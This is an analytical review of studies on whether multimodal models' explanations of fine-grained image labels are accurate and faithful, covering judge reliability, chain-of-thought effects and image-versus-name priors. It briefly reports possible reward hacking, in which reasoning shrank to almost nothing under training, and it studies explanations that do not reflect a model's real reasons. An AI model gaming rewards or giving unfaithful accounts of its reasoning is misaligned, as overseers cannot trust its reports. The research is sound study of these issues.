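Across individual trials, however, better distinguishing scores did go with correct labels. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of values put the trials in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.30 and 0.35 for free text, feature lists and rules, and 0.21 for axioms. These correlations look low partly because wrong labels were rare. With free text, only 74 of 1,152 labels were wrong. Even if every one of those trials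 had scored below every correct one, with no ties among the scores, the correlation would have been only about 0.42. (Ties, which are common on a five-point scale, can raise that limit.)

Both results can be true because a dataset's average score depends mostly on the trials with correct labels. Suppose that explanations of correct texture labels average 3.75 and explanations of wrong ones average 2.25 (both figures are invented). If 85% of the labels are correct, the average is

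0.85 × 3.75 + 0.15 × 2.25 ≈ 3.53.

This matches the average for textures, even though explanations of wrong labels score 1.5 points lower in this example. Removing all the wrong labels would raise the average by only 0.22. The average for Flowers could then be 3.64 if explanations of correct labels were slightly less distinguishing there than for textures.

The flower trials are the study's best evidence that a correct label doesn't guarantee a distinguishing explanation. In the four conditions with explanations, only 11 of the 1,152 flower labels were wrong, so labeling errors can't account for the average explanation score of 3.64. Qwen's nearly empty axioms account for some of the shortfall, and harmless padding may account for more. But a model that identified the species almost every time still named many features that, according to the judge, didn't set the species apart from the other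 candidates.

The trial-level correlation is harder to interpret. The researchers suggest that when a model finds the distinguishing evidence in an image, it chooses the right label and can describe that evidence. Their results on the number of examples fit this account. Increasing the examples per category from one to five raised accuracy by 7.0 points and the distinguishing score by 0.26, the largest gain on any of the nine measures. Increasing the number of categories from two to four lowered the distinguishing score from 3.86 to 3.40, and no other measure fell significantly.

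The second effect would occur even if the models' descriptions of each image stayed the same. A feature that separates a flower from one alternative may not separate it from three, so adding alternatives makes a high score harder to reach.

Some of the correlation with accuracy may also come from how the measure is defined. Suppose a model labels a photograph of cat's-ear as a dandelion. An explanation that is true to the image can mention a forked stem, which is evidence against the label, or a yellow flower, which both plants have. It is hard to support a wrong label with features that are both visible and distinguishing, so explanations of wrong labels will tend to score low however the model arrived at the label. For free text, logical coherence correlated with accuracy just as strongly (0.36), which suggests that the judge gave explanations of wrong labels lower scores on several criteria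 at once.

Differences between models also contribute to the correlations, since each one combines the trials of all four models. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy and the highest average distinguishing score (4.18), while LLaMA had the lowest overall accuracy and the lowest average distinguishing score (3.05). That alone would produce some correlation, even if each model's explanations were no better when its label was right.

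### How far the judge's grades can be trusted

To save compute, the researchers did not show the judge the example images, so it had to rely on what it had already learned about the categories. To test whether this affected the grades, they had a second judge, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, grade the explanations once with the images and once without them.

Seeing the examples changed this judge's distinguishing scores by only 0.049 points on average. Its scores with and without the examples had a correlation of 0.627. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues interpret this as essentially the same ranking, but a correlation that size allows considerable reordering. They don't report how much the judge's scores vary when it grades the same material twice, so readers can't tell how much of the reordering came from the images. The comparison supports the average scores for each format better than the score of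 any single explanation.

With the example images, the second judge also scored distinguishing features 0.42 points higher than the main judge did, while its hallucination scores were almost the same. If those differences apply to free text, the hallucination score would rise from 4.46 to about 4.49 and the distinguishing-features score from 3.69 to about 4.11, which would halve the gap between them. The ranking of the formats is more reliable than the size of this gap because, according to the researchers, the second judge scored every format higher by about the same amount.

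Three researchers also graded a sample of 192 trials by hand, with two of them grading each trial. The table shows the correlation between the judge's score and the average of the two human scores.

| Measure | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Covers the relevant content of the image | 0.741 |
| Easy to understand | 0.732 |
| Follows instructions | 0.729 |
| Distinguishing features | 0.656 |
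| Logically coherent | 0.624 |
| Specific | 0.607 |
| Concise | 0.498 |
| Free of hallucination | 0.376 |
| Correct counts | 0.234 |

The judge's agreement with human graders on distinguishing features, 0.656, is reasonable, but it may overstate how well the judge recognises such features. A green or red border on the grading screen showed people whether each label was right. The sample also included at least one wrong label from every combination of model, dataset and format that had any. As a result, at least 50 of the 192 labels (26%) were wrong, compared with 8% of all explained trials. If the judge and the people both gave lower grades to explanations of wrong labels, that alone would produce some agreement. The study doesn't report how well the human graders agreed with each other, so there is no human benchmark for the 0.656.

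The researchers argue that the low correlation for hallucination doesn't mean the judge is unreliable. Most explanations scored close to 5, which leaves little variation to rank. That is a fair point about the statistic, but the human check still provides only weak support for the hallucination scores, including the 4.46 for free text.

Of all the measures, counting agreed least with the human graders, and the researchers say that even those graders found it hard to apply consistently. The two judge models hardly agreed with each other on it either, with a correlation of 0.169 when neither saw the examples. The researchers' own example of a correct label with a false explanation, the flower with the misdescribed petals, was a miscount they saw in preliminary experiments. Such miscounts doubtless happen, but the counting measure is weak evidence of how often.

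A judge model can also make the same counting mistake as the model it grades. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), the OpenAI models GPT-4.1 and o3 answered that a lion pictured with five legs had four, even when the prompt told them to locate each leg before counting. Similarly, a judge that expects a species to have five petals may accept "five petals" as correct when the flower in the photograph has six.

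Fluent explanations may affect judges more generally. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 multimodal models to decide whether answers to questions about images were correct. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without an explanation and 29.7% of the same answers with a plausible one. They also rejected fewer correct answers (12.6% instead of 23.3%), so the explanations mainly made them more accepting and didn't clearly change their ability to tell right from wrong. Two of the 14 judges, however, rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. GPT-5.4 mini, a later small model from the company that made the main judge in the classification study, rejected 17.7% of the wrong answers without explanations and 13.5% with them. It had written all the answers and explanations, which may partly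 explain why it rejected so few.

Cai and colleagues didn't test gpt-5-thinking-mini, and their task, accepting or rejecting an answer, differs from grading an explanation on nine scales. If the effect also occurs here, the judge's grades are probably too high, especially for whether the claims are visible in the image. It would also inflate the grades for explanations of wrong labels, which would weaken the correlation between distinguishing scores and accuracy. That bias counteracts the built-in link described above, and it isn't known which is larger.

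### Why formal explanations might be harder

Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues think the cause is instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns to follow requests. In their view, current models have been tuned for concrete tasks such as classification, but not for producing formal logic at the same time. They believe that doing both in one answer overloads the models, which then write statements that look like axioms but contain no visual evidence. The researchers did not test this hypothesis, and they used all four models as they were, already instruction-tuned.

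The strict format alone might explain Qwen's results. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) gave language models text-only reasoning problems and compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON and XML. Qwen3-8B, a text-only relative of Qwen3 VL 8B, lost an average of 6.6 points when the prompt asked for one of these formats. All six open-weight models tested lost accuracy on average, while three recent proprietary ones lost little or nothing. Gemini's stable accuracy and Qwen's fall both fit that pattern. But Gemma and LLaMA also have open weights, and with axioms Gemma lost only 2 points and LLaMA lost none.

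*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) reports that the effect depends on how much capacity the model has left over from the task. On difficult mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% when it had to answer in a detailed JSON format, largely because it ran out of space before finishing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89%. Haiku fell only to 80.7% when the prompt asked for the same content in ordinary prose. A lack of spare capacity would explain why Qwen, the smallest by total size of the three image classifiers with published sizes, lost the most accuracy, and why it lost more when it had only one example per category. LLaMA doesn't fit this explanation well, since it had the lowest accuracy without an explanation and lost nothing with axioms. However, Fan also found that accuracy without a format doesn't reliably predict how much a model loses with one, as Haiku and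 Sonnet started out almost equal.

The classification study can't separate these possibilities, because the axiom condition changes the format, the amount of text and the required content all at once. Asking for the same definitions in plain sentences would isolate the effect of the notation. To test the instruction-tuning hypothesis, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one with examples of formal explanations and one without, and give both the same images.

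## How writing an explanation affects the label, and whether it reports the reason

When a multimodal model writes an explanation before its label, the explanation becomes part of the input for the label, since each token depends on the ones before it. For an image x, an explanation e and a label y, the two possible orders are

explanation first: P(e | x) × P(y | x, e)

label first: P(y | x) × P(e | x, y).

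An explanation can affect the label only if the model writes the explanation first. Writing "the stem is unbranched", for example, makes the model more likely to answer "dandelion" even if the stem in the photograph forks. Researchers call reasoning that a model writes before its answer a *chain of thought*.

A chain of thought adds no new information about the flower, since the model can only draw on the photograph, the prompt and its training. It may still help. Every extra token gives the model another round of computation, and putting a feature into words may make it easier to recall which species has it. But an incorrect description is input too. Suppose a model labels 85% of flowers correctly without writing anything first, 95% after a correct description and 40% after an incorrect one (all three figures are invented). If a share p of its descriptions are correct, its accuracy is

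0.95p + 0.40(1 − p),

which exceeds 85% only if p is above about 0.82. A model that describes four flowers out of five correctly would do slightly better to keep quiet.

### Losses from written reasoning

Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, asked five open models to identify aircraft, flowers, cars and pet breeds in images, without giving them a list of categories. The models were from 2024 and 2025 and had 2 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked for only the answer, and the other asked for reasoning first. The table gives each model's average accuracy with each prompt, in percent, and the change in points on each dataset when it reasoned first.

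| Model | Average, answer only | Average, chain of thought | Change on aircraft | Change on flowers | Change on cars | Change on pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 60.5 | 55.9 | −1.6 | −0.9 | −25.8 | +10.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | −11.2 | −4.7 | −7.4 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.7 | 51.8 | −12.3 | −14.8 | −6.1 | +9.9 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 28.9 | 26.8 | −1.9 | −7.2 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
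| InternVL3-8B | 29.3 | 25.9 | +0.3 | −13.1 | −5.7 | +5.2 |

In Zhu and colleagues' results, chain of thought raised all five models' accuracy on pets, by 2.3 to 10.0 points, and slightly raised InternVL3-8B's accuracy on aircraft. This contradicts their statement that it consistently lowers accuracy across all the datasets. Including pets in the averages also understates the losses on the other datasets. Without pets, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average loss is 11 points instead of 6.

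The wording of the question may have affected the pets result. The only pet prompt the paper prints in full asks for the pet's "species", and "dog" is a direct answer to that. If models often gave only that answer, a chain of thought could have raised their scores just by getting them to mention a breed.

Scoring could account for some of the losses on cars. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference label or if the reference label contained it. By that rule, "Dodge Dakota" is correct for "2007 Dodge Dakota Club Cab", and so is just "Dodge", but an answer with the wrong year is not. If reasoning leads a model to give more detailed answers, the model can lose points without being any worse at recognising cars. Qwen2-VL-2B's answer-only accuracy on cars fell from 82.6% to 80.0% when the researchers fine-tuned it on the full correct labels, which fits this explanation. Formatting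 mistakes could also hurt only the chain-of-thought scores, because the graders looked for those answers inside special tags but read answer-only replies as they stood.

Even so, losses of 12 points on aircraft and 15 on flowers are hard to explain by scoring alone. They are far larger than in the five-condition experiment, where writing free-text reasons caused almost no loss. In that experiment, models chose among at most four categories and had seen examples of each, whereas here they had to come up with one of 37 to 196 names on their own.

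### Better reasoning and shorter reasoning

Poor reasoning might be the cause, so Zhu and colleagues tried supplying better reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each training image with its correct label and had it write at most 100 words of reasoning that led to the label. Then they fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2-VL-2B on the labels alone and another on the reasoning and labels, using four images per category. The copy trained on labels alone averaged 80.2%, while the copy trained on both averaged 72.0%.

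GPT-4o's reasoning didn't help this small model in this comparison, but cars account for most of the gap here as well. Accuracy on cars was 80.0% without reasoning and 52.3% with it. The two copies differed by 4.4 points on aircraft and were within half a point of each other on flowers and pets. Leaving out cars reduces the average gap from 8.2 points to 1.6.

In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to control the length of the model's reasoning directly. A reply earned one point for the right format, one for the right label and one if the length of its reasoning fell within a set range. The ranges went from 0–20 characters up to 60–80. Accuracy fell on every dataset as the required length increased, and the researchers conclude that length is the key factor in what they call the "Cost of Thinking".

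The longest range is about the length of one short sentence, such as "The flower head is yellow and sits alone on a hollow, unbranched stem," which has 70 characters. The experiment therefore compared one sentence with almost nothing, so it doesn't show how elaborate reasoning would affect accuracy. The reward also didn't depend on whether the sentence was true or relevant, so the model could have met the length requirement with filler. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Zhu and colleagues observed only the fall, starting from the shortest range.

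Without a reward for length, the model's reasoning became shorter during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could be reward hacking, since the reasoning isn't scored and the model can skip it without penalty. Their most accurate system, which averaged 86.5%, earns its length reward only if the reasoning has at most ten characters, the length of the word "unbranched", so it gives practically no explanation before the label.

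### What counts as the baseline

Lawrence, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *You May Speak Freely*, also found losses from step-by-step prompts, in a different comparison. The model replied freely to a question such as "What is the species of bird in this image?" The same model then read its reply, without the image, and chose the matching category from the full list. Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified 59.88% of birds from 200 species this way. When the researchers forced the reply to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy fell to 54.93%.

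The baseline of 59.88% comes from letting the model reply freely rather than asking for only a label. The study also includes a prompt that asked for only the species, followed by the same second step. All figures are percentages averaged over 15 wordings of the question.

| Model and dataset | Species only | Free reply | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, birds | 47.7 | 59.9 | 54.9 |
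| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flowers | 63.2 | 78.0 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, birds | 47.0 | 49.6 | 39.9 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, flowers | 51.2 | 62.2 | 39.2 |
| InternVL3-8B, birds | 13.8 | 18.5 | 19.1 |
| InternVL3-8B, flowers | 32.5 | 37.5 | 30.8 |

For Qwen, step-by-step reasoning was less accurate than a free reply but 7 points more accurate than giving the species alone on both datasets. For Llama, it was less accurate than either. The free reply was more accurate than the species alone in all six rows, which counts against a general claim that extra words reduce accuracy.

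This doesn't show that describing the bird first helps. A free reply can name the species before describing it, in which case the description had no influence on the name. Longer replies may also be easier to match to the list. In a hand-labelled sample, about 35% of free replies gave an answer that wasn't on the list, and extra detail could help the second step find the nearest entry.

*Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which Zhu and colleagues cite, reports that chain of thought can lower models' performance on tasks where deliberate thinking makes people do worse. This parallel may help predict which tasks it will hurt models on, though people and models may fail for different reasons.

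### Gains from trained reasoning

Reasoning can also raise accuracy if a model has learned to compare similar categories. In *Fine-R1* (2026), He, Geng and Peng trained 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages.

The first stage used 404 worked examples from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. Each example describes the image, lists a few likely categories, compares them and then names one. The researchers used the correct label to select hints about relevant visible features for the larger model, but it had to name the category on its own. They sampled its replies until one named the correct category and also included it among the listed candidates. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, GPT-4o started from the correct label and justified it.

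The second stage was reinforcement learning with sets of three images: the image to classify, another of the same category, and one from the category that looks most similar. For a reply o to a question q, training increases the ratio

π(o | q, x) / π(o | q, x_neg),

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the reply, x is an image of the right category and x_neg is the look-alike. This resembles the likelihood ratio of a distinguishing feature, except that it uses the model's own probabilities instead of how often the feature occurs. "It has a yellow flower" is about as probable for a photograph of cat's-ear as for one of a dandelion, so its ratio stays near 1. A reply that depends on the unbranched stem should have a higher one.

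The training data covered 60% of the categories in six datasets, with four images per category. The test was multiple choice and also included the other 40%. Here is the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training, in percent (several figures follow from differences that the paper reports):

| Training | Categories in the training data | New categories |
|---|---|---|
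| None | 77.4 | 71.9 |
| Supervised, labels only | 81.4 | 65.8 |
| Reinforcement learning without reasoning | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning, no worked examples | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| Fine-R1, both stages | 89.0 | 81.4 |

Without any training, asking for step-by-step reasoning barely changed overall accuracy, which was 74.7% without it and 74.8% with it. Training on labels alone improved accuracy on familiar categories but reduced it on new ones. Only the two-stage training improved both substantially. The 7-billion-parameter Fine-R1 reached 88.7% overall, compared with 84.4% for SigLIP-L, the most accurate matching model in the comparison.

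These results show that reasoning before the label doesn't always lower accuracy, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasoning text. The models trained without reasoning also lacked the look-alike images and the worked examples from a model about ten times larger. A fairer control would use the same sets of images and the same reinforcement learning but have the model write only a label.

On a second test, in which models had to name the category without options, the worked examples alone raised the score by 13.3 points and the rest of the training added about 3 more. Some of that gain probably came from more specific answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model picked the right breed for 83.5% of pets from familiar categories when it had options. Without options, it scored only 26.3%, compared with 81.6% for Fine-R1, on a scale where a general term like "dog" earns nothing. The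 untrained model evidently recognised many breeds that it didn't name. This makes it more plausible that chain of thought helped on pets in the other study by making answers more specific. The multiple-choice results don't depend on how specific a model's own wording is.

He, Geng and Peng also tested whether training had improved what the model extracts from an image. They fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal image features, which identified 84.3% of birds before the training and 85.0% after. The features that separate the species were apparently already present before the training, and the researchers conclude that training improved the model's use of them. However, their accuracy figures measure only whether the label is correct, so the comparisons Fine-R1 writes could still contain false claims about the birds.

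### Early answers and little use of the image

Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied what happens during the reasoning. They tested models on charts, computer-generated scenes and general visual questions, not species or car models. Chain of thought lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 83.4% to 79.2% on charts and from 70.8% to 67.0% on general questions, but barely changed it on generated scenes. Results for InternVL3.5-4B were similar. The researchers link the losses to two problems.

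One is early commitment. The researchers cut the reasoning off at each step, added "Therefore the answer is" and recorded the probability of the correct answer. In some models, that probability was already high before the first word of reasoning. On charts, the index of early commitment was 0.94 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 0.77 for the 7-billion-parameter version and 0.24 for InternVL3.5-8B. If the probability is high from the start, the reasoning a model writes may have no bearing on its answer.

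High confidence in the correct answer isn't necessarily a fault, since some questions need no reasoning. The two Qwen models were also almost equally accurate on charts (78.4% and 79.2%) despite differing in commitment. The index is more informative about explanations than about accuracy, because if the answer was settled before the reasoning began, the reasoning can only justify it.

Models may also make little use of the image while they write. Sinha and colleagues replaced the image with a blank one, kept the reasoning text and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answer fell. On charts, the average drop was 0.06 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.97 for the 7-billion-parameter version. If these are natural logarithms, the real image made the correct answer about 1.06 times as probable for the smaller model and 2.6 times as probable for the larger one. On generated scenes, the drop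 was almost the same for both models. A small drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the image, because the reasoning text may already contain what the model needed from it.

They also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the smaller models, attention to the image was patchy during the reasoning and peaked when the model gave its answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in fine-grained classification. As the text grows, it competes with the image for the model's attention, and an early mistake about a petal then leads to more mistakes. They didn't test this. Fine-R1's look-alike images would counteract the problem, because a reply that doesn't depend on the image is equally probable for both flowers, so that part of the training doesn't reward it. Sinha and colleagues propose a more direct remedy,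 an objective that penalises committing to an answer early and rewards attention to the image. They report that it makes chain of thought more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on reasoning does.

### Stating a rule that the researchers know

A chain of thought can change the label without stating the model's actual reason for choosing it. For example, a model might write about the stem and then choose "dandelion" because the added words happen to suit a common plant. Researchers can check an explanation against the actual reason only if they know that reason, and for photographs of flowers they usually don't.

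Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024), in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, got around this by using text and making up the rules themselves. They finished most of the work by June 2023, so the results describe GPT-3 and the first GPT-4 and say little about how often current models would fail. Their test set, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of simple rule, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". For that rule, the test works like this:

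1. The model sees short strings of five words or digits with the labels "True" and "False". "Song lizard rain gate bush" would be true and "river fire lamp stone bell" false.
2. It labels new strings of the same kind.
3. It labels altered strings, in which the decisive word might have a spelling mistake, capital letters or extra spaces. These show whether the model has learned this rule or a similar one.
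4. It states the rule, either by choosing between two options, such as "contains the word 'lizard'" and "starts with the word 'lizard'", or in its own words.

A rule other than the one the researchers had in mind also counts as correct if it describes the model's labels across a wide range of ordinary and altered strings.

The next table shows each model's average accuracy, in percent, on the three rules it classified best. The prompt contained 64 examples, and the models had no additional training.

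| Model | New strings | Altered strings | Chooses the rule (chance is 50) | States the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99.0 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 93.1 | 100 | 71.9 |

GPT-3 classified almost as well as GPT-4 but could hardly ever explain how. Sherburn and colleagues tried to train it to do so. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 until it labelled both ordinary and altered strings with over 90% accuracy for ten rules, but it failed every time it was asked to state those rules. They then fine-tuned it again on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still scored 0% on seven of the ten and above 15% on only one. Choosing between two options was easier, and after similar training GPT-3 did better than chance on nine rules.

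This is a clear case of a model that could classify but couldn't explain its classifications, although GPT-3 had limitations that later models don't share. It hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, and training it to write only "True" or "False" may have weakened its ability to write anything else. It also had only ten rules from which to learn what an explanation should look like.

GPT-4's success is harder to interpret than GPT-3's failure. The labelled examples were in GPT-4's prompt when it stated the rule, and a person could have worked out the rule from them without ever having classified a string. Sherburn and colleagues therefore treat a good score as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

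*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports that some models learned logical rules from examples about as accurately as people. But it argues that a model could reach that accuracy with a complicated function that only approximates the rule, and that even a model that uses the rule may be unable to state it, just as people can learn rules they can't put into words.

All of this is harder with photographs. "Contains the word 'lizard'" fully describes a rule for labelling text, but there may be no equally short and complete description of how a model recognises dandelions.

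### Swapping the label and the explanation

Even when no one knows the true reason, researchers can check whether the explanation affects the label. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) and LLaVA-1.5-7B (2023) the same images and instructions, changing only whether the explanation or the answer came first. Consistency is the share of items on which both orders produce the same answer. Liang and colleagues argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the order should hardly affect the answer.

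For one photograph of orange vehicles at an airport, the order of the answer and explanation changed LLaVA's answer. The correct answer was "air traffic". When LLaVA answered first, it chose "air traffic" and wrote that the vehicles help planes move safely. When it explained first, it wrote that they were probably shuttles or trucks for passengers and luggage, and then chose "shuttle". After fine-tuning on explanations, it answered correctly in both orders. But when it answered first, it then wrote that the vehicles were passenger shuttles, which supports a different option.

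On the easier questions about everyday photographs, Qwen's consistency was 91.5%, and its accuracy was 86.2% with the explanation first and 87.8% with the answer first. Two sets of answers with those accuracies must agree on at least 74% of the questions, so some of the consistency follows from the accuracies alone. On the harder questions, Qwen was 4.3 points more accurate with the explanation first, and LLaVA was 10 points less accurate. There were only 70 of these questions, so the differences amount to three answers for Qwen and seven for LLaVA.

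The effects were larger when the models judged whether a photograph contradicts a sentence. Qwen's F1 score for recognising contradictions was 79.2% when it gave the explanation first and 52.1% when it gave the answer first. The two orders produced the same answer for only 58.1% of these items. Fine-tuning on explanations raised agreement to 93.5% and both F1 scores to nearly 90%.

The matching test shows why such swings need careful reading. The models had to decide which of two similar images fits a caption. Qwen's accuracy was as follows, in percent:

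| Correct image | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| First | 71.5 | 42.5 |
| Second | 55.5 | 82.5 |
| Average | 63.5 | 62.5 |

The averages for explaining first and answering first are almost equal, although the two orders differ greatly within each row. Qwen seems to have favoured the first image when it explained first and the second when it answered first. LLaVA chose the first image nearly every time in both orders. Its consistency was above 94%, even though it wasn't really comparing the images.

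High consistency is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful, because a model that ignores its explanation will give the same answer whether it answers or explains first. A model whose label does depend on its explanation may change its answer when it has to answer first, so low consistency can be a sign that the explanation affects the label. Formatting errors also lower the consistency score. Without fine-tuning, Qwen made more of them when it explained first, for instance by writing out a caption instead of giving its number. Liang and colleagues conclude that explaining first works reliably only in larger models, but both models they tested have 7 billion parameters.

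### What the label and the explanation depend on

Other tests change the input or the reasoning and watch the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, adapted several from text-only models and applied them to four multimodal models of 7 billion parameters from 2023 and 2024: BakLLaVA, two versions of LLaVA-NeXT and mPLUG-Owl3. The tests translate easily to flowers:

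- Add "I think it's cat's-ear" to the prompt. If the model switches to cat's-ear and its explanation mentions only petals, the explanation has left out a cause of the label.
- Insert some other phrase into the prompt, and check in the same way whether it changes the answer without appearing in the explanation.
- Cut the chain of thought short, insert a mistake or replace part of it with filler. If the label stays the same, it probably didn't depend on that text. Paraphrasing works the other way round, because a label that depends on the content should survive a change of wording.

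Parcalabescu and Frank call these tests of *self-consistency*, because they compare a model's outputs with one another and don't examine how it arrived at them. Earlier scores on such tests ranged from 0% to 100% for the same models and data. One reason is that a long enough search will find some phrase that changes the answer, so a model can look worse because the researchers tried more phrases.

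Their own measure, CC-SHAP, doesn't require such edits. It uses Shapley values, which estimate how much each part of the input contributes to an output. The Shapley value of an image patch is the average change in the output's probability when that patch is added, across the possible combinations of the other parts. CC-SHAP calculates these contributions once for the answer and once for the explanation, then compares them. The score is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. If a model chose "dandelion" because of the lawn but then described the stem, different patches would contribute to the two outputs and the score would be low.

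Most of the four models were less self-consistent than text-only language models. In every task, the prompt's text contributed more than the image. The image contributed significantly more to the explanations than to the answers, and the difference was larger for chains of thought than for explanations written afterwards. One would expect this if the models often answered from the wording of the question and then described the picture.

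This finding is hard to reconcile with Sinha and colleagues' observation that models make weak use of the image during reasoning. Both results may be right, because their models were newer, their tasks were different, and attention doesn't measure the same thing as contribution to the output. Some of the difference between answers and explanations would also exist even if the explanations were faithful, because describing a picture requires more detail from it than choosing an option does. And an explanation that correctly names three of 21 cues would score below 1 on CC-SHAP, because the label also depended on the other 18.

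## Whether the description comes from the image or from the category's name

A multimodal model can draw a description from the photograph, which reaches the language model through the vision encoder and connector, or from what the language model learned about the category from text in its training data. The category's name can prompt the model to use what it learned from text even when the photograph doesn't show the features described.

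If a photograph shows a typical dandelion with its stem in view, a model could get the words "unbranched stem" from either the image or the category's name. To find out which one it used, researchers need cases where the two would lead to different descriptions.

### Pictures that contradict the name

One way to get such cases is to edit the picture. *Vision Language Models are Biased*, the study with the five-legged lion, also asked five models yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" All five answered every question correctly on unaltered pictures of seven kinds of subject. When the pictures were altered so that the correct answer was "no", average accuracy was 25%, below the 50% expected from guessing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21%. A model that always answers "yes" would also score 100% on the unaltered animals, so that score is weak evidence that any of the models counted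 legs.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) applies the same idea to colours and sizes, using edited images of objects whose usual appearance is well known. If a picture shows a blue strawberry and the model calls it red, the word can't have come from the picture.

A false name in the prompt can also conflict with the image. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) added false hints to questions about bird photographs, for example that the bird seemed to be a black-footed albatross. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on true/false questions fell from 71.5% to 28.7%, and InternVL3's fell by 20.9 points. Qwen lost only 11 points on multiple-choice questions. Some deference to a user's hint is reasonable, but an accuracy far below 50% means that Qwen usually followed the hint over the photograph.

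Researchers who collect descriptions differ on whether to give the model the category's name. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) leaves out the species name when it asks InternVL3-8B for visible traits, to avoid bias. *SARE* (2026) supplies the category name with example images and asks for behaviour as well as markings. A still photograph rarely shows behaviour, so part of that description will come from text. That is acceptable in a class description, which may draw on any good source, but it becomes a problem if someone reads the description as a record of what the images show.

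Leaving out the name isn't a complete safeguard either, because the model may recognise the animal and base its description on the name it inferred.

### Attributes from the name and from the image

*Finer* (Kim and Ji, 2024) asked models to list the distinguishing physical attributes of a species, once from its name and once from a photograph without the name. The models were LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, each with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and GPT-4V, all from 2023. Kim and Ji used five automatic measures to score each list for similarity to a reference list of the species' visible attributes, which GPT-4V had extracted from Wikipedia. The table shows two of these measures. Word overlap is ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words, and AlignScore uses a trained model to estimate whether one text is factually consistent with another.

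| Model | Word overlap, from name | Word overlap, from image | AlignScore, from name | AlignScore, from image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 22.3 | 17.5 | 18.9 | 15.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 20.6 | 19.7 | 15.7 | 13.3 |
| InstructBLIP 7B | 19.0 | 16.0 | 15.0 | 10.2 |
| InstructBLIP 13B | 13.7 | 10.9 | 13.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4V | 24.3 | 22.7 | 10.5 | 5.1 |

The list from the category's name was closer to Wikipedia in 23 of the 25 comparisons (five models on five measures). Many of the differences are small; on BERTScore, they range from 0.2 to 2.0 points. Which model did best also depends on the measure, since GPT-4V had the highest word overlap but the lowest AlignScore.

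Kim and Ji conclude that the models have knowledge about the species but fail to use it when they receive a picture. The direction of the results supports this, but the comparison favours the name in two ways. First, a model that receives the name doesn't have to identify the species. In a separate test on the same collection of wildlife photographs, LLaVA-1.5 13B identified the species correctly less than 2% of the time and GPT-4V 19%. Second, the reference describes the species in general, and Kim and Ji acknowledge that some of its attributes may not show in a particular photograph, for instance because the wings are hidden. A model that listed only the visible attributes would lose points for omitting the others. The scores therefore measure whether a list is true of the category, not how well it matches the photograph.

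From a photograph of the dragonfly *Orthetrum triangulare*, GPT-4V listed an elongated body, two pairs of wings, six legs, compound eyes and a segmented abdomen. These are all correct, but they apply to practically any dragonfly. From the name, it listed a blue tail, broad wings, a white throat, a dark head and a banded tail. This list is more specific, but it omits the broad apple-green stripes on the thorax given in the Wikipedia attributes and includes a white throat, which those attributes don't mention. The name let the model recall some information about the species, but that information was incomplete and possibly wrong.

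When GPT-4V listed features from an image, it didn't always draw them from the image. For a photograph of an Affenpinscher, a small dog with a monkey-like face, it listed "ears that are either erect or floppy". For an Embraer ERJ 145, it listed jet engines either under the wings or at the rear of the fuselage. Anyone looking at the dog or the aircraft can see which it is. These phrases describe dogs and jets in general, so the model had apparently recognised the broad category and generated the features from its name. A generic description can therefore come from a category's name, as a textbook one can, but from a less specific name.

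Kim and Ji also had LLaVA-1.5 name the species from the written attributes alone, and it did better than from the photograph. So the language model could connect features to names, at least when someone else had already described the features.

### Matching things that have no name

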